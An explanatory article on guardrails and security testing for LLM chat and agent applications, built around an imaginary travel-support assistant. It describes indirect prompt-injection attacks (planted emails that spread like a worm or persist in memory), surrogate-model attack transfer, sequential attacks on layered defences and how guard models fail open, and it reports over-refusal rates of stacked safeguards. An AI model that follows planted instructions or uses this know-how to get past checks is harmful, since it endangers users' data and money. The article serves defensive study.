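# Guardrails for dialogue applications built on large language models, and how to test their security

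## What is a guardrail, and what is it meant to stop?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies put these models inside products that talk with people, such as customer-service chatbots and office assistants. A *dialogue application* is the whole product, which includes the model and its instructions, conversation history, documents, memory and tools. A *guardrail* is a check around the model that blocks, changes, flags or limits the model's input, its output, or what the system does as a result.

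Companies add guardrails because a model on its own can give dangerous advice, disclose private data or follow a stranger's instructions. Developers train models to avoid these failures, which helps but does not fully prevent them. According to *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, no current generative AI system is immune to such misuse, even with safeguards.

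Most software is easier to protect. A web form that asks for a date can reject everything that isn't a date, whereas a chat window has to accept whatever people type, and the right answer to someone's tenth message may depend on their first. Nakano, Takeuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Systems Engineering*, single out these two features, unrestricted input and many turns, as the reason why testing a dialogue system differs so much from testing other software. (A *turn* is one user message and the reply to it.)

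### An assistant for a travel company

An imaginary travel company has a support assistant on its website. The assistant remembers customers between visits, reads their emails and the company's help pages, looks up bookings, and can issue refunds. Simpler assistants already exist. Changi Airport in Singapore, for example, runs AskMax, a chatbot that answers passengers' questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. During a pilot scheme for testing AI products, the Paris firm PRISM Eval attacked AskMax with automatically generated prompts (AI Verify Foundation, *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails*, 2025).

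Suppose a customer writes that the airline has cancelled her flight to Lisbon and asks for a refund. Before the model replies, the application assembles a long input for it. The input begins with the developer's standing instructions, called the *system prompt*, which state the assistant's purpose and when it may give refunds. It then includes the earlier messages in the conversation, any notes the assistant saved about her on previous visits, and a few passages on cancellations that a search has retrieved from the help pages (engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). Her new message comes last.

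The model can now reply, or it can write a *tool call*, a structured request to run a function, here a booking lookup. Ordinary software runs the lookup and adds the result to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. On this second pass it might call the refund tool. A model that acts in several steps like this is called an *agent*.

That text comes from several sources. The company wrote the system prompt and the help pages. The customer wrote her messages, and the model wrote its own replies and the notes in memory. If the assistant opens the support inbox, anyone with the email address may have written part of the text. A booking record may contain a free-text field that a hotel filled in.

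### One stream of text

The system prompt, the user's messages and the results of tools all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. Developers mark each part with special tags and train models to give some parts more authority than others. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the order for the company's own models as system first, then developer, user and tool.

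The tags are only more tokens, though. The model tends to respect them because of its training, but no mechanism enforces this. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many of the security problems in these applications to data and instructions sharing one channel. It compares the flaw to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it.

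David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two is dangerous because SQL injection can be prevented. Programmers can send the database the command and the visitor's text separately, so that it never runs the text as a command. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such separation, so prompt injection may never go away the way SQL injection largely has.

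In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained small classifiers, called probes, to recognise the tag from a model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probes could learn only from the tags. Yet when the researchers tried text whose style belonged to one role and whose tag belonged to another, the probes identified the role that matched the style. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probes found the least role confusion and 70% of the time where they found the most. Probes need access to a model's internals, so these results come from models with downloadable weights, and closed models may differ.

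Training can narrow the gap. OpenAI trained an experimental version of GPT-5 Mini on conversations with conflicting instructions, and its score on an internal test of conflicts between system and user instructions rose from 0.84 to 0.95 out of 1. Its score on conflicts between system and developer instructions stayed at 0.86. These scores are respectable for a product that gets an occasional odd request, but less reassuring when someone can keep trying until the model fails.

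### Safety inside the model and checks around it

The safety that a model learns in training sits in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and goes wherever the model goes. A guardrail sits outside. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", define guardrails as external defences that monitor and control what passes between user and model while leaving the weights alone. On their account, an attack on a guarded system succeeds only if it gets past both the guardrail and the model's own training. Write P for the attacker's prompt, R for the model's response and G for the harmful goal. For a guardrail that reads prompts, success means:

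Assess(P) = allow, and Judge(R, G) = true

In words, the guardrail allowed the prompt, and the response still caused the harm. For a guardrail that checks responses, R replaces P in the first condition.

Some guardrails apply fixed rules, such as a list of banned phrases. Others use a *guard model*, a separate model that judges whether text or an action breaks a policy. A guard model can be a trained classifier or a second language model.

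Wang and colleagues focus on harmful text, but the travel company needs to guard against more than that. A rule that sends every refund above €200 to a human is also a guardrail, even though it doesn't examine the conversation. Developers can put checks before the model, after it, or around its tools.

The company can rarely fix the model itself. *SoK* (2026), a separate survey of jailbreaks with the same abbreviated title, distinguishes defenders who can retrain a model and watch its internals from those who see only inputs and outputs. A business that rents its model over the internet is usually in the second group, but it can still rewrite the system prompt, decide what the assistant may read and do, and add guardrails.

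### Who causes the failures

A *jailbreak* is input that a user gives a model to make it produce content its developer meant it to refuse. *Prompt injection*, a term from 2022, is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is *direct* when the attacker types that text into the chat, and the same message can also be a jailbreak. It is *indirect* when the text arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result, in which case a third party wrote it and the user is often the victim.

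Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person prompting the model. Greshake and colleagues built a mock assistant with much the same tools as the travel company's. It could search the web, open pages, read and send email, consult an address book and keep notes in memory. They pointed out that an outsider could put instructions on a web page and wait for a search to bring them up, send them by email, or trick users into pasting them in.

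In one demonstration, a planted email got the assistant to send the same instructions to people in the address book, as a computer worm would. In another, the assistant saved part of the attack to its memory. After a reset it behaved normally until the user asked it to recall the last conversation, when it began following the attacker's instructions again. The researchers also found that Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, followed planted instructions even though its filters stopped similar instructions when a user typed them into the chat. These demonstrations gave no success rates and used models that are now several generations old, but Ye and colleagues were still measuring the same attack route three years later.

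The same failure in the travel assistant can start with a hostile user, an outsider who plants text, or an ordinary customer who means no harm.

| Failure | Hostile user | Outsider who plants text | Ordinary user, by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice | Talks the assistant into explaining how to get a banned item past airport security | Plants text that makes the assistant recommend a fake visa site | Asks how many sleeping tablets to take on a long flight and gets a confident wrong answer |
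| Leaked bookings | Poses as another traveller to obtain an itinerary | Sends an email that makes the assistant forward customers' records | Shares a surname with a stranger and receives the stranger's details |
| Unauthorised refund | Argues the assistant into a refund that the rules forbid | Plants a refund order in a message the assistant will read | Asks how refunds work, and the assistant issues one |
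| Off-topic promise | Gets the assistant to "agree" to an absurd price and keeps the screenshot | Plants a false policy that the assistant repeats | Asks about compensation for a missed wedding and hears that the company will pay |

The last column matters as much as the other two. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, updated its list for language-model applications in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection came first, disclosure of sensitive information second, "excessive agency" third and misinformation seventh. In the travel company's case, excessive agency would mean an assistant with more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires.

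That order, however, reflects practitioners' judgement. If the ranking used only recorded incidents, prompt injection would not make the top ten, while misinformation would be among the most frequent problems. OWASP explains that teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clear cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the record is also consistent with injection being rarer than security people fear.

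### What an attacker can reach and see

The difficulty of an attack depends a good deal on what the attacker can access or change. A customer in the chat window can send messages and read the replies, which NIST calls *query access*. An outsider who sends an email that the assistant will read has *resource control*, the ability to alter the assistant's source material, but may never see a reply. Anyone with a model's published weights has *model control*, the ability to change its parameters, as do customers of some services that offer fine-tuning.

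Attackers also differ in what they know. A *white-box* attacker has access to the model's internals and can calculate how each change to a prompt shifts the output. A *black-box* attacker sees only the replies, including refusals, and has to work by trial and error. Some services fall in between because they return the log probabilities the model gave to possible tokens along with the text. These can show an attacker that a failed attempt came close, which a plain refusal would not reveal. NIST lists withholding them as a possible defence, though doing so has some drawbacks for legitimate users.

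Keeping the model's internals secret offers limited protection, because an attacker can practise on a *surrogate*, a different model with open weights, and then try the successful attacks on the real target. NIST notes that some attacks transfer in this way. If the travel company built its assistant on an open-weight model, the attacker could download the same model and practise on that. The company's system prompt and guardrails would still be hidden, at least at first.

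### Testing the model and testing the product

*Red-teaming* means testing a system, with permission, by attacking it as an adversary would. Testers often report an *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that a human or automatic judge decides have reached their goal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, warn that two such rates often can't be validly compared, because the tests define attacks and success differently.

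The success rate depends on whether testers count attempts or goals. If they try each of 20 goals ten times on the travel assistant and succeed in 20 of the 200 attempts, the rate per attempt is 10%. If those successes cover 12 of the 20 goals, the rate per goal is 60%.

It also matters whether the testers attacked the model alone or the product built on it. The model's developer tests the model, and cannot know that a travel company, for example, will connect it to a refund tool. A model that did well in the developer's tests may also be less safe in a product. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a paper from Singapore's government technology agency and the University of California, Berkeley, cites experiments in which adding document retrieval made models less safe, and others in which small changes to the system prompt did.

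The AI Verify Foundation, which ran the pilot that included AskMax, drew the same lesson. Its *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) calls for a shift in focus from the safety of models to the reliability of the whole systems around them. Tests by more than 30 companies in that pilot then informed IMDA's voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). For the travel company, testing the application means attacking the assistant while its inbox, memory and refund tool are all connected to test accounts, then checking whether any money moved.

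## Where do guardrails sit in an application, and does adding layers help?

The travel company can check text wherever it enters or leaves the model, and it can check every action the model tries to take. Suppose the customer with the cancelled Lisbon flight asks for her €180 back. She gives her booking reference and volunteers her card number. Her request can pass through seven checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | What it covers | What it can do | Added delay | What it can't catch |
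|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input check | Her message, sometimes earlier ones | Reject, mask or rephrase | Almost none for a rule, a fraction of a second for a guard model | Text that arrives later from documents or tools |
| Developer instructions | Everything the model reads | Tell the model to refuse, ask a question or escalate | Slight, since the model reads a longer prompt | Any case where the model ignores them |
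| Retrieval check | Help pages and emails, before the model reads them | Drop or clean a passage | One check per passage, often in parallel | A false policy in ordinary wording |
| Dialogue flow | Her message and its place in the conversation | Pick the next step, ask a question, hand over to a human | Up to two extra model calls | Requests that match no flow |
| Tool-call check | The function, its arguments and its result | Block, ask her to confirm, escalate | Almost none for a rule, minutes or hours for a human | A permitted refund made for a bad reason |
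| Output check | The draft reply | Block, redact, make the model try again | A guard-model call, or a whole new reply | Actions the assistant has already taken |
| Log | All of the above | Alert staff | Almost none | Anything, at the time it happens |

### Following the refund request

Some input checks are ordinary code. A payment card number has a known length and a check digit, so a short program can find it and replace it with a placeholder before it reaches the model. Names and medical conditions have no fixed pattern, so finding them takes a trained model. Rules can also block harmless messages and miss harmful ones. A ban on the word "bomb" stops a customer who wants to pack bath bombs but misses someone who describes a bomb without using the word. If a masking rule also hides the booking reference, the application can't look up the booking.

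Her message passes. So would the same message from someone whose flight had left on time, since an input check knows nothing about bookings.

The developer's instructions come next, and might tell the model to ask for a missing booking reference or to pass complaints about injuries to a human. The model follows these instructions only because it was trained to, so they are not strictly a guardrail, but they take little effort to add and usually work.

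The search then returns passages from the help pages, and developers can easily forget to check these passages. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes a standard chat endpoint that checks the user's message and the model's reply, and a separate endpoint to which developers can send retrieved text and tool data. A company that connects only the chat endpoint may therefore leave open the route that Greshake and colleagues used against Bing Chat. Even a good retrieval check won't detect a planted page that says in normal prose that every delay earns €600.

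The model now requests a refund. Ordinary code can confirm that the booking belongs to the customer who is logged in, that the airline did cancel the flight, and that €180 is no more than she paid. The refund is below €200, so no human needs to approve it. The tool's result needs checking too, because a booking record may contain text that a hotel wrote.

The last guardrail is an output check, which can search the draft reply for forbidden content, personal data and promises the company doesn't make. Personal data is hard to check because the customer is entitled to see her own itinerary, and pattern matching can't identify whose itinerary it is. The check therefore has to compare the details with her account.

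If another program will read the reply, a format check can verify that the amount is a number and the date exists. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) describes how Guardrails AI, another toolkit, responds to a failed check by writing a corrective prompt and having the model generate the answer again. Each retry requires another generation, and an answer in the correct format can still be false.

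The log should record the tool calls, which checks ran and the result of each. It won't stop a bad refund, but without it nobody can work out why the assistant paid the wrong person. The log also accumulates personal data, which the company may need to mask there as well.

### NeMo Guardrails and Colang

NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from the chip company NVIDIA, puts most of these checks in one piece of software that sits between the user and the model. It calls them *rails*. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five kinds:

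- Input rails check the user's message before the model runs. They can, NVIDIA's documentation notes, reject a message, mask parts of it or rephrase it.
- Retrieval rails filter documents.
- Dialogue rails steer the conversation.
- Execution rails check tool calls, including their arguments and results.
- Output rails check, edit or block the reply.

Input and output rails are the most common. Dialogue rails are the unusual part, and developers write them in a small programming language called Colang. According to NVIDIA's *Colang Language Syntax Guide*, its main building blocks define user messages, flows and bot messages. A simplified refund flow might look like this:

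```
define user ask for refund
  "I want my money back"
  "Can I get a refund for my flight?"

define flow refund
  user ask for refund
  $refundable = execute check_booking
  if $refundable
    bot confirm refund request
  else
    bot explain refund rules

define bot explain refund rules
  "We can't refund this ticket online."
```

"Ask for refund" is a *canonical form*, a short standard label for what a message means. According to NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts*, the toolkit searches all the developer's example sentences for the five most similar to the customer's message and puts them into a prompt along with the conversation. A language model then writes the label. If a flow matches the label, the toolkit follows it, which here means running the booking check. If the flow leads to a reply that the developer wrote in advance, the customer gets exactly that text. Otherwise, the model writes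 the reply.

When no flow matches, the toolkit asks the model to choose the next step. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) present this as an advantage in *NeMo Guardrails*, the paper that introduced the toolkit, because a developer who has written a flow for booking bus tickets should get something sensible when a user asks for a flight. This is less desirable when the flow contains a refund rule. The model can also give a request a label that isn't on the developer's list, so an oddly worded request may miss the refund flow. Flows make ordinary refunds predictable, but the company should enforce the limit on refund amounts in the refund tool.

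Scripted conversations are also faster. In NVIDIA's worked example, a greeting with a matching flow and a prepared answer took one model call and 0.48 seconds. A question about the capital of France matched no flow, so it took three calls and 1.79 seconds. Rebedea and colleagues had reported that guarded replies had roughly three times the delay and cost of unguarded ones. Developers can now request all three steps in a single call.

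The 2023 paper also tested input and output checks with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time. The system blocked 93% of a set of harmful prompts without any rails and close to 99% with both checks, which also blocked 2% of helpful requests. Using both checks worked better than using either alone. Another rail used a language model to judge whether the retrieved passage supported the reply. It was right about 80% of the time, so it would help catch invented promises of compensation but would still miss many.

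For questions with no document to check against, the researchers sampled several answers and tested whether they agreed, on the theory that a model's made-up answers vary from one attempt to the next. With this check, GPT-3.5 Turbo deflected or marked as doubtful 95% of questions with false premises, up from 65%. The test was very small (20 questions), and the check would miss a mistake that the model makes every time.

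The toolkit has changed a good deal since then. NVIDIA's *Colang Guide* describes Colang 2.0, a redesign that can run several flows at once, but it is still in beta and version 1.0 remains the default. NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support* describes two engines for running the rails. One runs everything, including dialogue flows. The other is faster and mainly handles input, output and tool calls, but it runs no dialogue flows and keeps no conversation state.

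Both engines can run several checks at the same time, so the customer waits only as long as the slowest check takes. The faster engine can also start generating a reply while the input checks are running, and discard it if one of them blocks the input.

A check can also crash, time out or return something unreadable. The application must either *fail closed* and block the text, or *fail open* and let it through. NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, which cover the toolkit up to version 0.24.1, describe a recent fix that stopped the software from counting an unreadable answer from a content-safety model as a pass. Before the fix, a broken guard model could look the same as one that approved everything. The company can test whether its application fails open by switching off its guard model and sending a few messages.

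### Checking a reply while the user reads it

Chatbots usually *stream* their replies, showing the text as the model generates it, which makes output checks much harder. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company that checks only complete replies has two poor choices. It can hold back the whole reply until the check finishes, or show the text immediately and withdraw it after the user has read it.

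NeMo Guardrails checks the reply in pieces. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives the default as 200 tokens at a time, plus the last 50 tokens of the previous piece to give the check context for sentences that cross the boundary. By default, the user receives each piece before the check runs. If the check blocks a piece, the stream stops with an error, but the user may already have read 200 tokens, or around 150 English words, which is enough to include a promise of compensation that the user could screenshot.

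Developers can check each piece of a response before showing it, so the user never sees blocked text but waits longer for the first words. Smaller pieces shorten the wait but give each check less context. Checking 250 tokens at a time can also miss harm that only becomes clear across a long answer.

A guardrail can also edit a reply as it streams. OneTrust, a privacy-software company, documents a tool that replaces a phone number with asterisks mid-reply or stops the reply. Any such tool has to hold back the first few digits until it can determine whether they are part of a phone number.

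Several research groups have looked for a better way to divide a reply for checking. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that single tokens carry too little meaning for stable decisions, and check one sentence at a time instead. Their system keeps a small buffer, so that while the user reads one sentence, the guard model checks the next and the main model writes the one after that. It caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones.

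Seven harmless replies lost in every hundred would be far too many for a support desk, although the test sets contain much more sensitive material than refund requests. The losses arise partly because each extra check on a reply adds another chance of a false alarm. Llama Guard 3, a guard model built to judge complete replies, flagged 59% of the safe replies in Yu and colleagues' own test set at least once as the text came in.

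Li and colleagues trained a monitor to judge unfinished replies, using replies with labels on individual words. It did about as well as monitors that read the whole reply, after seeing 18% of the tokens on average. The operator sets how many suspicious tokens it takes to stop a reply. A lower number stops harmful text sooner but interrupts more harmless replies. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) instead trains a guard model to forecast how harmful the rest of a reply is likely to be, using many sampled continuations as training examples. On streamed replies, it scored 81.9 on F1, a combined measure of misses and false alarms on which 100 is perfect, modestly better than the 80.4 of an existing guard model.

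None of this should apply to the refund itself. The tool call that issues it has to wait until its checks have finished, because the application can't stop a payment partway through as it can a reply.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one layer says nothing about whether the others will miss, the share that gets past all three is:

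0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If three layers all miss the same 10% of attacks, the second and third add nothing, and 100 times as many attacks get through as the 0.1% that would if the layers' misses were independent. The layers' individual miss rates aren't enough to tell which case applies.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that examine the same input. Write p₁ and p₂ for their miss rates and ρ for the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they always coincide:

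Both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, the share that gets past both is 1% plus 9% times ρ, the correlation between their misses. With no correlation, 1% of attacks get through, a tenfold improvement over a single layer. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get through, so the second layer still stops nearly half of the attacks the first one misses, but the improvement is much smaller.

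False alarms add up in the other direction. If any one of five checks can stop a message, and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages independently, the share of harmless messages they stop is:

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049, or 4.9%

If the five checks all flag the same harmless messages, their combined false-alarm rate is only 1%. Overlap therefore means fewer interruptions for ordinary customers, but also fewer attacks caught. False alarms add up over a conversation. If errors are independent across both checks and messages, the five checks will interrupt about 40% of harmless ten-message conversations.

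### Do real layers fail independently?

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested layered guardrails on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which a guardrail should block. The layers were a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the 560. Together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The rules alone did worse than either judge, missing 13.4%, but the rules and one of those judges together missed only 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected from independent errors.

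A mediocre layer that works differently from the existing ones can help more than a good layer that works the same way. Using a second judge from another company didn't help much, since judges from different vendors tended to miss the same actions. When Yang added rules for cloud computing, the rule layer caught 17 more dangerous actions in one set of cases, but each of the four judges had already caught them.

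One limit of these results is that nobody was adapting attacks to the guardrails. The rule layer also missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in that unfamiliar area before the extra cloud rules were added, and a layer that misses that many isn't much use, however independent it is. On another research team's collection of risky commands, the rules and judges were only about halfway to independence.

One judge in Yang's study often answered "review", which passes the decision to a human. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those answers counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. For the travel company, the right figure depends on whether anyone reads the review queue and whether the refund is held until they decide.

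Deliberate attacks are a harder test of layered guardrails. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) found that one pipeline stopped every attack of one kind, but 71% of attacks succeeded when they targeted its layers in sequence.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, behind a stack of seven safeguards. One of the seven, a guard model, provided nearly all the protection. By itself it cut the success rate of their main attack from 74% to 3%, but raised the refusal rate on a set of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones from 8% to 26%. With all seven layers, the system refused 83% of the harmless prompts, and the attack succeeded 2% of the time, which isn't distinguishable from 3% in a test of that size.

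The researchers also tested the six weaker layers together, without the guard model. These let 57% of attacks succeed, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. Combining the layers' separate test results had predicted 47%. None of the four pairs of layers the researchers tested did better than the stronger layer in the pair did alone.

The extra refusals came partly from the layers interfering with one another. When the seven layers were tested separately, their refusals added up to 60% of the harmless prompts. The assembled system refused another 23% that no single layer had refused. One layer changed the system prompt and another altered the user's text, so the layers received different input than in the separate tests. Vicuna is an old and weakly protected model, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a current product, but the interference could well do so because many current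 guardrails also rewrite text.

The effect of guardrails also depends on the underlying model. *NRT-Bench* (2026) put language-model agents in charge of a simulated control room and attacked them with and without the same stack of guardrails. In one set-up, the guardrails cut the attack success rate by 16.7 percentage points when the agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, but raised it by 9.8 points when they ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers suggest that the guardrails reacted to structured output such as action requests, while the Claude agents put more of their harmful turns into ordinary prose. That would explain why the guardrails failed to help, but not why they made things worse. If the travel company switches models, it can't assume that last year's test of its guardrails still holds.

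## How does a guard model decide what to block?

Many of the layers in those tests were guard models, which take in text and return a verdict. Some learn what counts as harmful from thousands of labelled examples, while others follow a policy that the developer sends with each message. The choice affects how long the customer waits and how much work it takes the travel company to change a rule.

### Scores and thresholds

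The simplest guard model is a small classifier. It turns the message into a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The developer picks a threshold, and the application blocks any message that scores above it.

Suppose the customer with the cancelled flight writes "I'll kill someone if I don't get this refund", and the classifier scores her message 0.7. A threshold of 0.5 would block her message, and the assistant would stop helping an angry but harmless customer. If the threshold were 0.9, the assistant would keep helping her, but some real threats would also get through. Training doesn't determine the right threshold, so the company has to choose one based on how many ordinary conversations it is willing to interrupt.

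As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, a classifier like this is not trained on the policy itself. People apply the policy to thousands of examples, and the classifier learns whatever the examples marked unsafe have in common. If the policy changes, people have to label new examples and retrain the classifier.

Small classifiers can still perform very well. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes three, with 22 million, 86 million and 304 million parameters. On AEGIS 2.0, a public set of labelled prompts, the largest had an F1 score of 87.5, compared with 77.3 for Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters. The 304-million-parameter classifier had an advantage because its training data included other examples from AEGIS 2.0. On two datasets that it hadn't trained on, it scored 79.0 and 70.0.

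Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, another very small classifier, scored below 9 on AEGIS 2.0. The score is low because Meta built the model to detect jailbreaks and prompt injection, and a plain request for something harmful is neither. A company that picks a guard model by its size and speed could easily end up with one built for the wrong job.

Islam and Surdeanu's classifiers also highlight the words behind each verdict. To get training data for the highlights, the researchers asked a language model why each prompt was safe and then why it was unsafe, and used its answers only when it rejected the false premise. When they hid the top highlighted word in AEGIS 2.0 prompts, the 86-million-parameter classifier's F1 fell from 86.5 to 66.7. Hiding the top three lowered it to 40.4. The highlighted words do seem to drive the verdict, but depending so heavily on three words is a concern because an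 attacker can choose different ones.

### A fixed list of harms

In 2023 Meta fine-tuned Llama 2, a general-purpose language model, into a guard model called Llama Guard. The application gives it a list of harm categories and the conversation, and asks whether the latest message violates any of the categories. Llama Guard writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. The probability it assigns to "unsafe" can serve as a score, so a developer can set a threshold for this model too.

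A language model can already interpret much of what people mean, so it needs fewer labelled examples to become a guard model. According to *TRACE* (2026), Meta trained the first Llama Guard on about 14,000 examples. Later developers have used far more. Alibaba, for example, trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million. Qwen3Guard comes in sizes from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters and has a third label, "controversial", which each developer who uses it can count as harmful or harmless.

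The latest Llama Guard in *TRACE* is version 4, from 2025, with 12 billion parameters. *RePolicy* (August 2026) and *OwlSight* (October 2026) both still compared against Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard. A newer model, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (June 2026), has 4 billion parameters and can check an image along with the prompt and reply. It labels the prompt and reply separately, which is useful when a customer asks for something harmful and the assistant correctly refuses.

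*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers, including general-purpose models that were asked whether a text was harmful. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard did best on undisguised harmful prompts. With its "controversial" label counted as harmful, it caught 94.9% of these prompts and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones, taking 0.19 seconds per prompt. OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5%, which wasn't a significant difference, but took almost four times as long. The false-alarm test was easy because it left out borderline prompts, and zero out of 300 is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 1%.

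The specialised models did much worse at spotting jailbreaks. Waibl and colleagues put harmless requests in forms that jailbreaks use, such as role-play, and counted any flag as a false alarm. The typical specialised detector flagged about half of them, compared with 14% for the typical general-purpose model. One commercial product, Lakera Guard, caught 95.3% of jailbreaks but flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. The researchers think such detectors react more to the form of an attack than to what the user wants. A detector like this could flag a child's request for the travel assistant to talk like a pirate.

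On prompt injection, by contrast, the dedicated detector PIGuard did better than the general-purpose models. It caught 92.1% of injections with 0.3% false alarms, while none of them caught more than 69.2%. But the general-purpose models were asked about harm, not injection, so asking about injection might close some of the gap.

### Policies that the model reads

A fixed list doesn't cover many of the travel company's own rules. No standard set of harms includes promising compensation that the airline hasn't agreed to, for example. Developers can try adding a category. *TRACE* lists Llama Guard 4 as not supporting custom categories, but *OwlSight* added its own to the model's standard template and ran it anyway. The model will return an answer, though Meta didn't train it on that category.

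OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, for this situation. It comes in versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The application sends it a policy and a piece of text, and it returns a verdict and its reasoning. The travel company could write its compensation rule and enforce it the same day. OpenAI had already built a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding a model for reaching the same judgements as human experts.

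OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tested the models on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right on every policy. The larger version got 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%, while gpt-5-thinking, a much more expensive general-purpose OpenAI model, got 43.2%. On ToxicChat, a public collection of messages to a chatbot, the smaller version had an F1 score of 79.9 and the larger one 79.3.

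Those are decent scores for models that had only a short written policy to work from. But Islam and Surdeanu list a score of 82.2 for a classifier with 770 million parameters that was trained on ToxicChat itself. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat a model that works from a written policy. The travel company doesn't have that many examples of improper promises, so a written policy is probably its best option.

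Developers should keep a guard model's policy simple. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on policies written for 1,000 conversations, asking them to list exactly which rules each conversation broke. With about 16 independent rules per policy, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard got the full list right 38.6% of the time. When the policies included exceptions and conditions, its score fell to 2.0%, while that of GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, fell from 54.0% to 35.3%. The hardest policies also used invented terminology, and on these GPT-5.5 scored 12.9% and gpt-oss-safeguard 0.2%.

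Refund rules are full of exceptions. A ticket may be non-refundable unless the airline cancels the flight, in which case the customer gets her money back unless she has accepted another flight. When Zhang and colleagues asked gpt-oss-safeguard about one rule at a time and included the parts of the policy that affected that rule, its score on policies with exceptions rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. So the model could apply most of the rules but struggled to combine them. This method takes more calls to the model, because each rule needs its own.

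The test is stricter than the company needs. The conversations broke between five and seven rules on average, and a model failed if it missed even one. To block a reply, the application only has to detect that it breaks some rule. Language models also wrote and labelled the policies. Human experts agreed with just over 90% of the labels they reviewed, so a few of the answers marked wrong may have been right.

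Some of the errors would matter in practice, though. Models often matched a keyword without checking who said it or whether the speaker was denying it. A guard model that makes this mistake could flag "we can't promise you €600" as a promise of €600.

### Reasoning before the verdict

gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning before it answers, and other guard models now do the same. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, built one called ARBITER with 8 billion parameters. It first writes the best case that a prompt is safe, then the best case that it is unsafe. It then compares the two, and gives its label and the phrases that support it. Each of the two cases can be at most 24 tokens long, and the comparison 40.

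ARBITER scored 87.2 on AEGIS 2.0, no better than the 304-million-parameter classifier. It did better than the classifier on datasets that neither had trained on, scoring 84.2 and 71.8 against 79.0 and 70.0. A version of ARBITER scored 95.6 on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process. On the same test, Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 87.0 and the newer, larger Llama Guard 4 scored 83.3.

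It's not clear how much of this comes from the reasoning. The same base model, trained to answer immediately, scored 83.9 on AEGIS 2.0 in one run, against 87.1 with the full method. Adding the two-sided reasoning but keeping ordinary training lowered the score to 77.8. The improvement depended on a training method that gives the final label more weight than the long text before it, and the researchers report no test of that method without reasoning.

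Reasoning clearly slows a guard model down. ARBITER took 0.664 seconds per prompt on a single high-end chip, while the version without reasoning took 0.067. A delay of two thirds of a second is tolerable before a refund, but less so when the application checks every sentence of a streaming reply. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* describes a guard model that lets developers turn reasoning off for standard harms and on for complex or unfamiliar policies.

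A guard model's written reasoning is not always a good explanation of its decision, though it appeals to companies that have to tell customers why they were blocked. Two people read 200 of ARBITER's answers and found that in about 15% of them the comparison didn't match the label that followed. OpenAI warns that the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard can include things that aren't in the policy.

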